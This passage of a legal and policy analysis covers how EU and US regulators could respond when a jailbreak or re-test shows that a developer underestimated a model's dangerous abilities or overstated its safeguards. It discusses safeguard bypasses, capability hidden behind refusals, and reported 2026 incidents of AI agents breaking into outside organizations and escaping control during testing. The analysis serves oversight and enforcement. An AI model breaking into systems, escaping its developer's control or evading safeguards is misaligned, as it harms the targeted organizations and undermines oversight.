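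A non-signatory has not promised five random samples or 20 business days of testing, so the Commission can't fault it merely for leaving those out. But it still has duties to test and mitigate. If the developer scored refusals as failures to do the task, the Commission could argue that its testing doesn't reflect the state of the art under 1(a), and the developer would have to explain how its method could detect an ability that the model refuses to use.

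Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that, under the Commission's guidelines, developers that sign the Code get more trust, while non-signatories can expect more requests for information and have to answer in more detail. In May 2026, Meta was the most prominent large developer that had not signed.

### The duties in the four cases

The four invented cases involve different duties. In all of them, a model counts as dangerous if it can solve at least 50 of the 100 tasks.

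| | What the re-test found | Duty most likely breached | Provisions of the Code to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | The estimate was right and the model is below the threshold, but its safeguards block little | Possibly none | Measure 4.1 |
| Case 2 | The developer missed a dangerous ability, and the safeguards block little | Capability testing under 1(a), assessment and mitigation under 1(b) | Appendices 3.2 and 3.4, Measures 4.1 and 5.1 |
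| Case 3 | The developer missed a dangerous ability, but the safeguards held against this bypass | Capability testing under 1(a), assessment under 1(b) | Appendices 3.2 and 3.4, Measures 4.1 and 7.6 |
| Case 4 | The estimate was right and the model is above the threshold, but its safeguards block little | Mitigation under 1(b), perhaps safeguard testing under 1(a) | Appendix 3.3, Measure 5.1 |

In case 1, the regulator may have found no breach. The developer's case for release never relied on the safeguards, so it needs little safeguard testing under Appendix 3.3, and under Measure 5.1 it needs to do only what keeps the risk acceptable, which may be nothing. The developer could still be in breach if it had told the Commission, in reply to a formal request, that the model's refusals were hard to bypass. It would also have to act if it could foresee the model crossing the threshold soon, for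 example because it planned to give the model better tools.

The apparent breaches in Case 2 may all come from one mistake, the bad capability test, so the Commission should start there. It could also find a failure to mitigate, since the danger was real whatever the developer believed. But it has to keep any fine proportionate, and it would probably struggle to justify punishing the same mistake three times.

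The developer in case 3 missed an equally serious ability, but the bypass reached only 28 tasks, so the Commission has little evidence of inadequate mitigation. But the developer's stated reason for release has turned out to be false. To keep selling the model, it must now rely on safeguards that it may have tested only lightly, and Appendix 3.3 now requires it to test them much more deeply.

In case 4, the Commission needs the results of the developer's own attacks on its safeguards. If the developer's testers had used a jailbreak to get the model to solve 60 tasks and the developer released it anyway, its testing was sound, but it knowingly released a dangerous model with weak protection. If the testers had got the model to solve only 5 tasks and the regulator reached 65 with published methods, the developer also tested its safeguards badly. If the regulator's specialists instead needed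 months and a new technique to reach 65, the developer may have met both duties at release, although it would now have to review its case.

### How the Commission can re-test a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* sets out two grounds on which the AI Office may evaluate a model. The office can check whether a developer is complying with the Act if the documents it has obtained are insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In either case, it must consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. Before asking for access to the model, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards.

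An official can try a jailbreak from an ordinary customer account without using the evaluation power in Article 92. But the Commission can request mitigation measures only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious concern, so a bypass found informally may not be enough. After finding one, the AI Office would be safer opening a formal evaluation and repeating the test.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what a formal evaluation can involve. It took effect on August 10, eight days after the enforcement powers began. The European Commission can demand access to the model through an interface, or to its source code, weights or hosting infrastructure, at any level that the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation.

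The regulation does not mention helpful-only versions of models. If a developer has one, the Commission could probably demand it as a form of internal access. It is less clear whether the Commission could make a developer build one. If the Commission had the weights, though, its experts could train away the refusals themselves.

The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that could track its access. This stops the developer from learning the testers' bypass during the test and blocking it. Switching off logging may also disable monitoring that relies on the logs, so the Commission would need a separate run with logging on to test that safeguard.

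The Commission may have difficulty finding outside experts. When it appoints one, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer under investigation, or any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the most experienced testers work with developers, as METR does with Anthropic. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude them, but the developer under investigation can object in writing to an expert's appointment.

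The Commission can also use other people's tests. Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Models that are no riskier than one the signatory has already assessed as safe are exempt. Signatories can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. An evaluator with both versions could make the same comparison as the regulator, possibly before the regulator has opened a case.

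### From urgent measures to a fine

The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must find, at least provisionally, that the developer infringed the Act. Showing that a jailbreak exists would not be enough, because in case 1 there is a jailbreak but perhaps no infringement. Articles 92 and 101, on which the regulation is based, don't mention interim measures, so a developer might challenge this power in court.

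Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential material removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file unredacted, except for the Commission's internal documents. The developer therefore has a real chance to show that the regulator tested the wrong version, allowed extra tries or relied on a faulty grader.

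The Commission can reopen a case it has closed, for example if it relied on incomplete or misleading information, or if the risk has changed significantly. In case 3, if the Commission closed proceedings after the bypass reached only 28 tasks and later discovered that the developer had withheld a helpful-only score of 60, it could reopen them. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, starting from the breach or, if the breach continued, from the date it ended. Requests for information or access restart that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

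The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but the current text of Article 101 sets the same maximum for all breaches. A developer that refuses to hand over a model for evaluation therefore risks as large a fine as one that tested it badly.

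### Whether the developer was at fault

The Commission can impose a fine only if the developer acted "intentionally or negligently". A new way to elicit a model's abilities can show that the developer's earlier estimate of them was wrong, but that doesn't mean the developer was careless.

Article 55 does not specify a date for judging the state of the art. The most natural reading is that a developer has to use the best methods available when it does its testing, since it could hardly be negligent for not using a method that nobody had invented.

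Suppose a developer tested a model in March and declared a score of 30. In November the Commission tests the same model with agent software released in September and gets 62. To judge the March test fairly, the Commission should repeat it with the best tools available in March. If the repeated test gives 33, the developer's work was about as good as anyone could have done at the time. If it gives 58, the developer could have found most of the missing ability with those tools and probably tested badly.

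Even with a result of 33, the developer's responsibility continues after March. The Code requires signatories to keep assessing a model throughout its life and lists better test methods as one reason to update the report. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. The Commission would want to know when the developer learned about the new software, whether it reran the test and what it did with the result. If the developer saw a score of 62 in September and left the published 30 in place, it could be at fault for those later months.

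Meeting the state of the art gives a developer less protection when the duty concerns safeguards. Paragraph 1(b) doesn't mention that standard, and Measure 4.2 lets a signatory go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable. A developer could use the best safeguards in the industry and still breach its duty, because they may not be good enough for a very dangerous model. It would have a better defense against a fine if it had tested them thoroughly and reasonably believed they were enough.

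Internal records would probably settle many disputes about intent. Signatories have to keep track of their key decisions on risk and explain in the Model Report how they decided to release the model. The Commission could look for a safeguards-off score that staff left out of the report, or a tester's warning about the same bypass. In case 4, a record that the developer had itself reached 60 tasks with a jailbreak would make it hard to call the release an honest mistake.

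The Commission must prove intent or negligence to fine a developer, but not to request corrective measures. If a developer did everything it reasonably could and its model still turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can ask it to reduce the risk without fining it.

### Re-assessing the model or repairing its safeguards

Underestimated capability and weak safeguards require different remedies. In case 4, the developer should strengthen the safeguards, and testing the model's capability again would add little. In case 3, the developer should repeat its capability tests, correct its report and decide again whether the risk is acceptable. A new classifier that blocked the regulator's bypass would not correct the false estimate. In case 2, the developer should do both, re-estimating capability first where possible because the estimate determines how strong the safeguards have to be.

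An incorrect estimate can also affect other models. Under the Code, a developer can do less testing on a new model if it is no more dangerous than an older one that counts as a safe reference. If the older model turns out to be more dangerous than the developer thought, it may lose that status. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete the testing it skipped, even if it repairs the older model's safeguards.

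The Commission's powers fit repair better than re-assessment. Where necessary and appropriate, it can ask for three kinds of measures under the European Commission's *Article 93*:

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54
- mitigation measures, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk
- restricting sales of the model, withdrawing it or recalling it

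These are formally requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined. Strengthening the safeguards in case 4 is clearly a mitigation measure. It is less clear which power covers repeating a capability test, because the power to request compliance refers only to Articles 53 and 54, and the duty to test is in Article 55. Christoph describes that power as covering a developer's obligations in general, which is broader than the text.

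The Commission has other ways to get a new assessment. It can test the model itself under Article 92 and confront the developer with the result. If the developer is a signatory, the Commission can hold it to its promise to update its report. The Commission could also argue that a developer can't mitigate a risk properly without measuring it, and so include new tests in a request for mitigation. If the danger is serious enough, it can ask the developer to restrict sales, which would give the developer a strong reason to repeat the tests quickly. The Commission could still fine the developer for the bad test that originally breached Article 55, but a fine wouldn't produce a new test.

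Developers can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behavior. In case 2, the developer might offer to block the regulator's jailbreak within a week, which would be quick and easy to announce. The Commission should not close the case on that basis, because this would not correct the capability estimate. It could ask for the commitments to include the new tests.

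New tests take longer than a patch. If the Code's 20 business days are a fair guide, customers could be using an underestimated model for at least another month. When the risk is not acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires a signatory to take steps as necessary, including restricting access. In case 2, a bypass already reaches most of the dangerous ability, which is a good reason to restrict access during the tests. In case 3, the safeguards have so far held, so closer monitoring may be enough.

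### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office started by requesting information from developers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after its powers began, and that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The office also set up tools for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

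Two days later, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. It did not write to some developers because it had already been in close contact with them. The answers on evaluators and monitoring would be useful in a dispute over a jailbreak. If they are insufficient, the office will also have met the condition for a compliance evaluation.

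In October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several attacks during the summer in which AI agents broke into outside organizations. The requests concerned OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three organizations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Euronews. The companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Virkkunen again mentioned security, external evaluation and monitoring, so it is unclear whether these requests were new or the same ones she had described in August.

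None of these accounts mentions a fine or a formal re-test of a model's safeguards. Christoph points out that the Commission's early cases under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, also produced no fines in their first year. Staffing may also slow the work. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, while Stan counted 36 in its evaluation unit in July.

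Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's break-ins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law covers models that escape during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, but Article 55 covers risks that arise from a model's development. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) includes evaluation before release among the Commission's powers, which would also depend on how a court resolves this conflict. The exclusion doesn't help a developer whose model is already on sale, so the Commission can re-test that model without waiting for a ruling.

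## Which duty was breached under United States law

United States law has no equivalent of the EU's Article 55. No federal statute requires an AI developer to test a model well or to make it resistant to jailbreaks. The states that regulate the most advanced models mainly require developers to publish truthful accounts of what they do about risk. A bypass therefore matters mostly as evidence that a published statement was false or that the developer skipped a procedure it had promised to follow.

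### What California's SB 53 requires

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train models above a set amount of computing power and that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliates. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. Four of its duties bear on a re-test:

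- The developer must publish a safety framework, and must also implement it and comply with it. The framework describes how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies mitigations and uses outside evaluators.
- When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders were involved.
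- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.
- It may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, its management of that risk or its compliance with its framework.

The ban on false statements exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must be met, so the exemption does not protect a developer that honestly believed its model was harmless but had no reasonable grounds for that belief.

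Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, late amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum from $10 million. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.01%, while the EU's 3% would be $300 million. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause covers only large ones, so SB 53 sets no fine for a smaller company that misleads the public.

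### No minimum for testing or safeguards

SB 53 sets no minimum standard for elicitation or safeguards. A developer's framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" thresholds and mitigations, but the developer chooses the approach. It could write that it tests only the finished model, once, with ordinary prompts. If it did that and reported the results accurately, a regulator who later found twice the capability would have shown that the method was poor, but not that the developer had broken its framework.

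GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the idea behind California's law, which is to trust developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. The statute gives those bodies few ways to do this. It creates channels for incident reports and protects employees who report violations to the attorney general, but it does not authorize public bodies to demand a model and test it.

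A successful bypass in a controlled test doesn't trigger incident reporting either. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but most of these involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The one exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, which is a different problem from a user getting past a refusal.

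### One bypass and two published statements

Suppose two developers sell models that behave identically. Both developers' frameworks treat a model as dangerous if it can solve 50 of 100 tasks that stand in for expert help with a biological weapon. The first developer reports that its model lacks this capability because it solved only 30 tasks. The second reports that its safeguards prevent users from getting such help. The attorney general's testers open ordinary accounts and use the same jailbreak on both models, and each model solves 60 tasks.

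| | "The model lacks this capability" | "Our safeguards prevent this use" |
|---|---|---|
| **What would make it false** | The model had the ability when the developer denied it | Users could get through more easily than the statement implied |
| **What the bypass proves** | That the statement was false, if the grading was sound and the testers didn't supply the answers | That the safeguards failed once, which may or may not contradict the statement |
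| **What would make it unreasonable** | Counting refusals as failures, or testing without obvious tools | Ignoring staff who had already got through, or not testing at all |
| **Records to ask for** | Task-by-task logs, scores from any helpful-only version | Results of the developer's own attacks, reports of earlier jailbreaks |

The attorney general has nearly everything needed to show that the first developer's report was false. A score of 60 is about two standard errors above the threshold and far above the declared 30. But if the developer wrote only "Our tests produced a score of 30", which was literally true, the attorney general would have to argue that readers would take it to mean the model was safely below the threshold. The error also has to be material, a word SB 53 doesn't define. If the true score were 35, the error would hardly qualify, since the model would still be well below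 the threshold of 50.

The dispute would then be about the exception, and SB 53 doesn't specify who must prove good faith and reasonableness. California courts usually put that burden on the party relying on an exception, but a careful attorney general would prepare to disprove both. As with negligence in Europe, reasonableness depends largely on whether the developer could have found the ability with the methods available when it tested. If the logs show that it counted refusals as failed attempts, the statement probably wasn't reasonable, because this danger was well known by 2025. The EU's Code of Practice has no legal force in California, but a developer that signed it would struggle to argue that nobody had told it to look for hidden refusals.

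The second developer can dispute that its statement was false. Read literally, "prevent" means that nobody gets through, so a single bypass would make the statement false. But if the developer went on to explain in the report that experts could probably get past the safeguards within several days, a bypass that took the attorney general's experts a week is consistent with it. The attorney general would need to show that the bypass was easier to find or use than the developer had led people to expect, so the testers' hours, their expertise and the number of blocked attempts all become evidence.

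The attorney general doesn't have to show that the second developer misjudged what its model can do. Capability still matters, because if the jailbroken model had given confident but wrong answers, the failure of its refusals would have little to do with catastrophic risk. The 60 solved tasks show that it had the capability. Internal test results could also settle whether a developer's claims about its safeguards were reasonable. A developer whose own testers had got the model to solve 55 tasks in an afternoon before launch could not reasonably write that its safeguards prevent the use.

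SB 53 therefore gives developers a reason to promise little. Anthropic and OpenAI already write that some jailbreaks will succeed, and a bypass can hardly prove that false. This is partly good, since the cautious statement is also accurate. But a developer with very weak safeguards can also protect itself by describing them vaguely.

### When the developer skipped a promised procedure

The attorney general may have an easier case under the duty to comply with the framework. Suppose the first developer promised in its framework to test a helpful-only version before each release but, according to the logs, tested only the finished model. That is a failure to comply, whatever the model can do. The exception for good faith applies only to statements, so an honest oversight is still a violation, though perhaps a less severe one.

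The re-test can help the attorney general decide what to investigate, though it doesn't prove this kind of violation. The likely explanations for the gap between 30 and 60, such as uncounted refusals or missing tools, each involve a step that the framework may have covered. If the developer published a redacted framework or report, SB 53 requires it to keep the unredacted information for five years. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can also report a violation to the attorney general, and the developer may not retaliate.

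How much this duty requires depends on how specific the framework is. A promise to "use appropriate elicitation" is hard to break, while a promise to "fine-tune the model on related tasks and give it at least ten attempts" is easy to check.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The example used biology because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. There must be a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or commit a cyberattack or certain serious crimes "with no meaningful human oversight".

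The last condition excludes much of what a cyber jailbreak reveals. If a bypassed model writes attack code that a criminal then uses, the criminal is supervising the attack, and the model's help seems to fall outside the definition. A false statement about that help might therefore not count as a statement about catastrophic risk. The Amazon researchers who bypassed Claude Fable 5 did several of the steps themselves, so their result would have been weak evidence under SB 53 even if it had contradicted something Anthropic had published. A bypass that got the model to run a whole attack alone would be much stronger evidence.

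The law also excludes information that anyone could find in a substantially similar form in another source, such as a textbook or a public database. A foundation model, the general-purpose kind of AI model that the law regulates, doesn't count as such a source. Anthropic's defense of Fable 5, that other AI models could do the same tasks, therefore wouldn't fit this exclusion.

### Which models the state laws cover

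SB 53 applies to a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, states in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer.

The law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, and Kaplan's figure apparently does too. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that the figure covers training after the initial run. Most of the year's Claude models are therefore probably not "frontier models" in California. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may still be, because, as a commenter replying to backslashN pointed out, "most" leaves room for them to have used more.

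Anthropic remains a large frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the compute threshold, or has started training one that it intends to take above it. But the ban on false statements refers to risk from the developer's *frontier* models, and the framework has to cover only those. If a regulator bypassed the safeguards on a Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and found a capability Anthropic had denied, Anthropic could answer that SB 53 didn't apply to the denial. The attorney general might reply that the denial was a false statement about the company's "management of catastrophic risk", or about its compliance with a framework that it applies to all its models. The first argument is difficult to make because the definition of catastrophic risk also refers to frontier models.

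Further training can push a model over SB 53's computing threshold. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 1 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, for a total of 9 × 10^25. If it then uses 2 × 10^25 to improve the same model, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and SB 53 covers the new version. The regulator therefore needs the training history of the exact version it jailbroke. Only the developer has reliable figures. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high, so an attorney general who relied on one could fail to prove that SB 53 covers the model, and lose before the court considers the jailbreak.

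| Law | Computing power that brings a model in |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 operations |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | No threshold |

The same bypass of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could therefore lead to a case in Brussels but have no consequences under California's AI law. This gap will matter more as developers get more capability from the same computing power. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definition of a frontier model, and to consider whether outsiders could verify which models the definition covers. The legislature would have to make any change.

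### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to rewrite much of it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A regulator that jailbreaks a model in December 2026 therefore can't use them yet.

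The original act would have given a re-test much more legal weight. It prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Deploying a model that was dangerous without safeguards, and whose safeguards were easy to bypass, could have breached that ban even if the developer had described the model perfectly. The ban appears not to have survived the act's amendments. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that they replaced much of the text with California's. California's law contains no such ban, but the amendments also kept several of the original provisions, so a lawyer who wanted to rely on the ban would have to check the consolidated statute.

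According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amended act covers the same models as California's and also defines large developers by revenue, whereas the original used computing power. It applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes, so being based in California doesn't exempt a developer.

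Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes New York's law as close to California's, with a few important differences. The two invented statements should therefore raise similar questions in both states about whether the model really lacked the ability and what the developer had led people to expect of its safeguards. The most promising difference for a regulator is that New York gives its Department of Financial Services broad authority to make and enforce rules. If that authority extends far enough, the department could require developers to report refusal rates or the version they tested, which would provide precise claims that a re-test could contradict. The department could not do this before the act takes effect, and a developer might challenge a rule that set a minimum for testing, since the legislature set none.

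Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Deception under the FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. It was written long before AI but applies to chatbots as it does to other consumer products. Under the FTC's 1983 Policy Statement on Deception, the commission has to show that a company made a claim or left something out, that this was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what they bought or did. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

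The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If a developer announced, without testing its model, that the model couldn't help with weapons, and this turned out to be true, California would have no case over the statement under SB 53. The FTC could still object that the developer had no grounds for it.

The bypass in the example would make it easy to show that the claim "the model lacks this capability" was false. Showing that the claim was material would be harder, since few people choose a chatbot because it can't help build a biological weapon. The FTC normally presumes that express claims and safety claims are material, but the developer could try to rebut this by arguing that the statement was in a technical report that customers don't read.

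"Our safeguards prevent this use" is closer to an ordinary product claim, especially if the developer makes it to businesses that put the model into their own apps and would be embarrassed by its misuse. In December 2024 the FTC brought a similar case against IntelliVision, a company that sells facial recognition software, alleging that it lacked adequate evidence for its claim that photos or videos couldn't fool the system. A jailbreak that got past a model's safeguards would be comparable to a photo that fooled the software. As in California, a developer that had warned customers about jailbreaks would be in a much better position.

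A first case usually ends in an order to stop making the claim, and fines mostly come later, if the company violates the order. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even when the company has made no false statement. It would have to show that weak safeguards were likely to cause substantial injury, that people couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the product's benefits didn't outweigh it. A laboratory jailbreak that harmed no one is weak evidence for that.

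### Whether any US body can compel a re-test

The European Commission can order a developer to hand over a model for testing, but no US authority clearly has that power. CAISI, the federal testing center, depends on agreements with developers, and the executive order of June 2 created only a voluntary framework. The Commerce Department showed that month that an export-control order can push a company into cooperating, but the ability to keep a model off the market doesn't give the department legal power to test it.

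Any of these bodies can open a customer account and try a jailbreak, which is how the attorney general in the example got 60 tasks solved. But they can't easily get the helpful-only version. Without it, they would probably miss a hidden ability like the one in case 3, where the unprotected model solved 60 tasks.

Investigators can demand documents. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, and the FTC can also demand records and testimony. Existing test results may be enough to show that a developer knew its statement was false. But a company that never tested its model with refusals removed has no results from such a test to hand over.

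A lawsuit could also give an attorney general access to a model's weights. Federal and California court rules let each side ask to inspect and test the other's electronically stored information, and an attorney general could argue that this includes the weights. The developer would object that the weights are a trade secret and that a model without refusals is dangerous to move, and a judge might settle on testing at the developer's own site. The attorney general would have to sue first, so this access would come late, but bypassing the safeguards from an ordinary account could supply enough evidence to file the case.

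### Enforcement so far

California is not known to have sought penalties under SB 53 itself. The closest case is its November 16, 2026 suit against OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. Those were failures to contain models during testing, so the case does not depend on a customer's jailbreak. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack and that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake.

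The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws on its first page, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisance. The unfair competition law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice, so the state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its case.

The complaint's arguments resemble those that would follow a bypass. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, which corresponds to a false safeguard statement, and that the company failed to follow its own internal policies, which corresponds to a skipped procedure. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little beyond public information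 and redacted messages. If the allegation about the subpoenas is right, a regulator can't count on getting task-by-task logs by requesting them.

The nuisance claim could matter more for future jailbreak cases, because it doesn't depend on anything the developer published. If a court accepts that testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards can be a public nuisance, a state might argue the same about selling such a model with weak safeguards. No court has yet ruled on this, and a state would have a stronger case after an actual attack, like the one on Hugging Face, than after a bypass that only its own testers had used.

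*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified. California wants money and a court order to stop the risky activities. The article also describes a June suit in which Florida's attorney general contends that OpenAI released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. That claim is closer to a complaint about poor capability testing, though SB 53 contains no matching duty.

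Duball wrote on October 2, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, that a Federal Trade Commission probe of OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate. The probe could end without a complaint, and it seems to concern security practices more broadly than jailbreaks.

### What the federal proposals would change

The main bill with published details is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, and the requirements would vary with the developer's size. In mid-November, a comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was still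 before Congress.

Audits would be the biggest change for hidden capability, if auditors could run the model. An auditor with a helpful-only version could find the 60 in case 3 before any regulator needed a jailbreak. An auditor who only compared the developer's paperwork with its framework would confirm that the developer had followed its procedure, but might never notice that the procedure missed half of what the model can do.

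President Trump has laid out a self-regulatory safety framework, which companies were starting to adopt in early October. Self-regulation adds no duty to test, but if a company publicly commits to a testing procedure under the framework and then skips it, the FTC or a state could treat the commitment as a deceptive statement.

Congress could also remove state duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act likewise aims for uniform national standards in place of varying state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress displaced it without passing its own ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, a regulator that had bypassed a model's safeguards would have to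 rely on general consumer law and show that customers cared about a statement that Anthropic or OpenAI had written mainly for governments and safety researchers.
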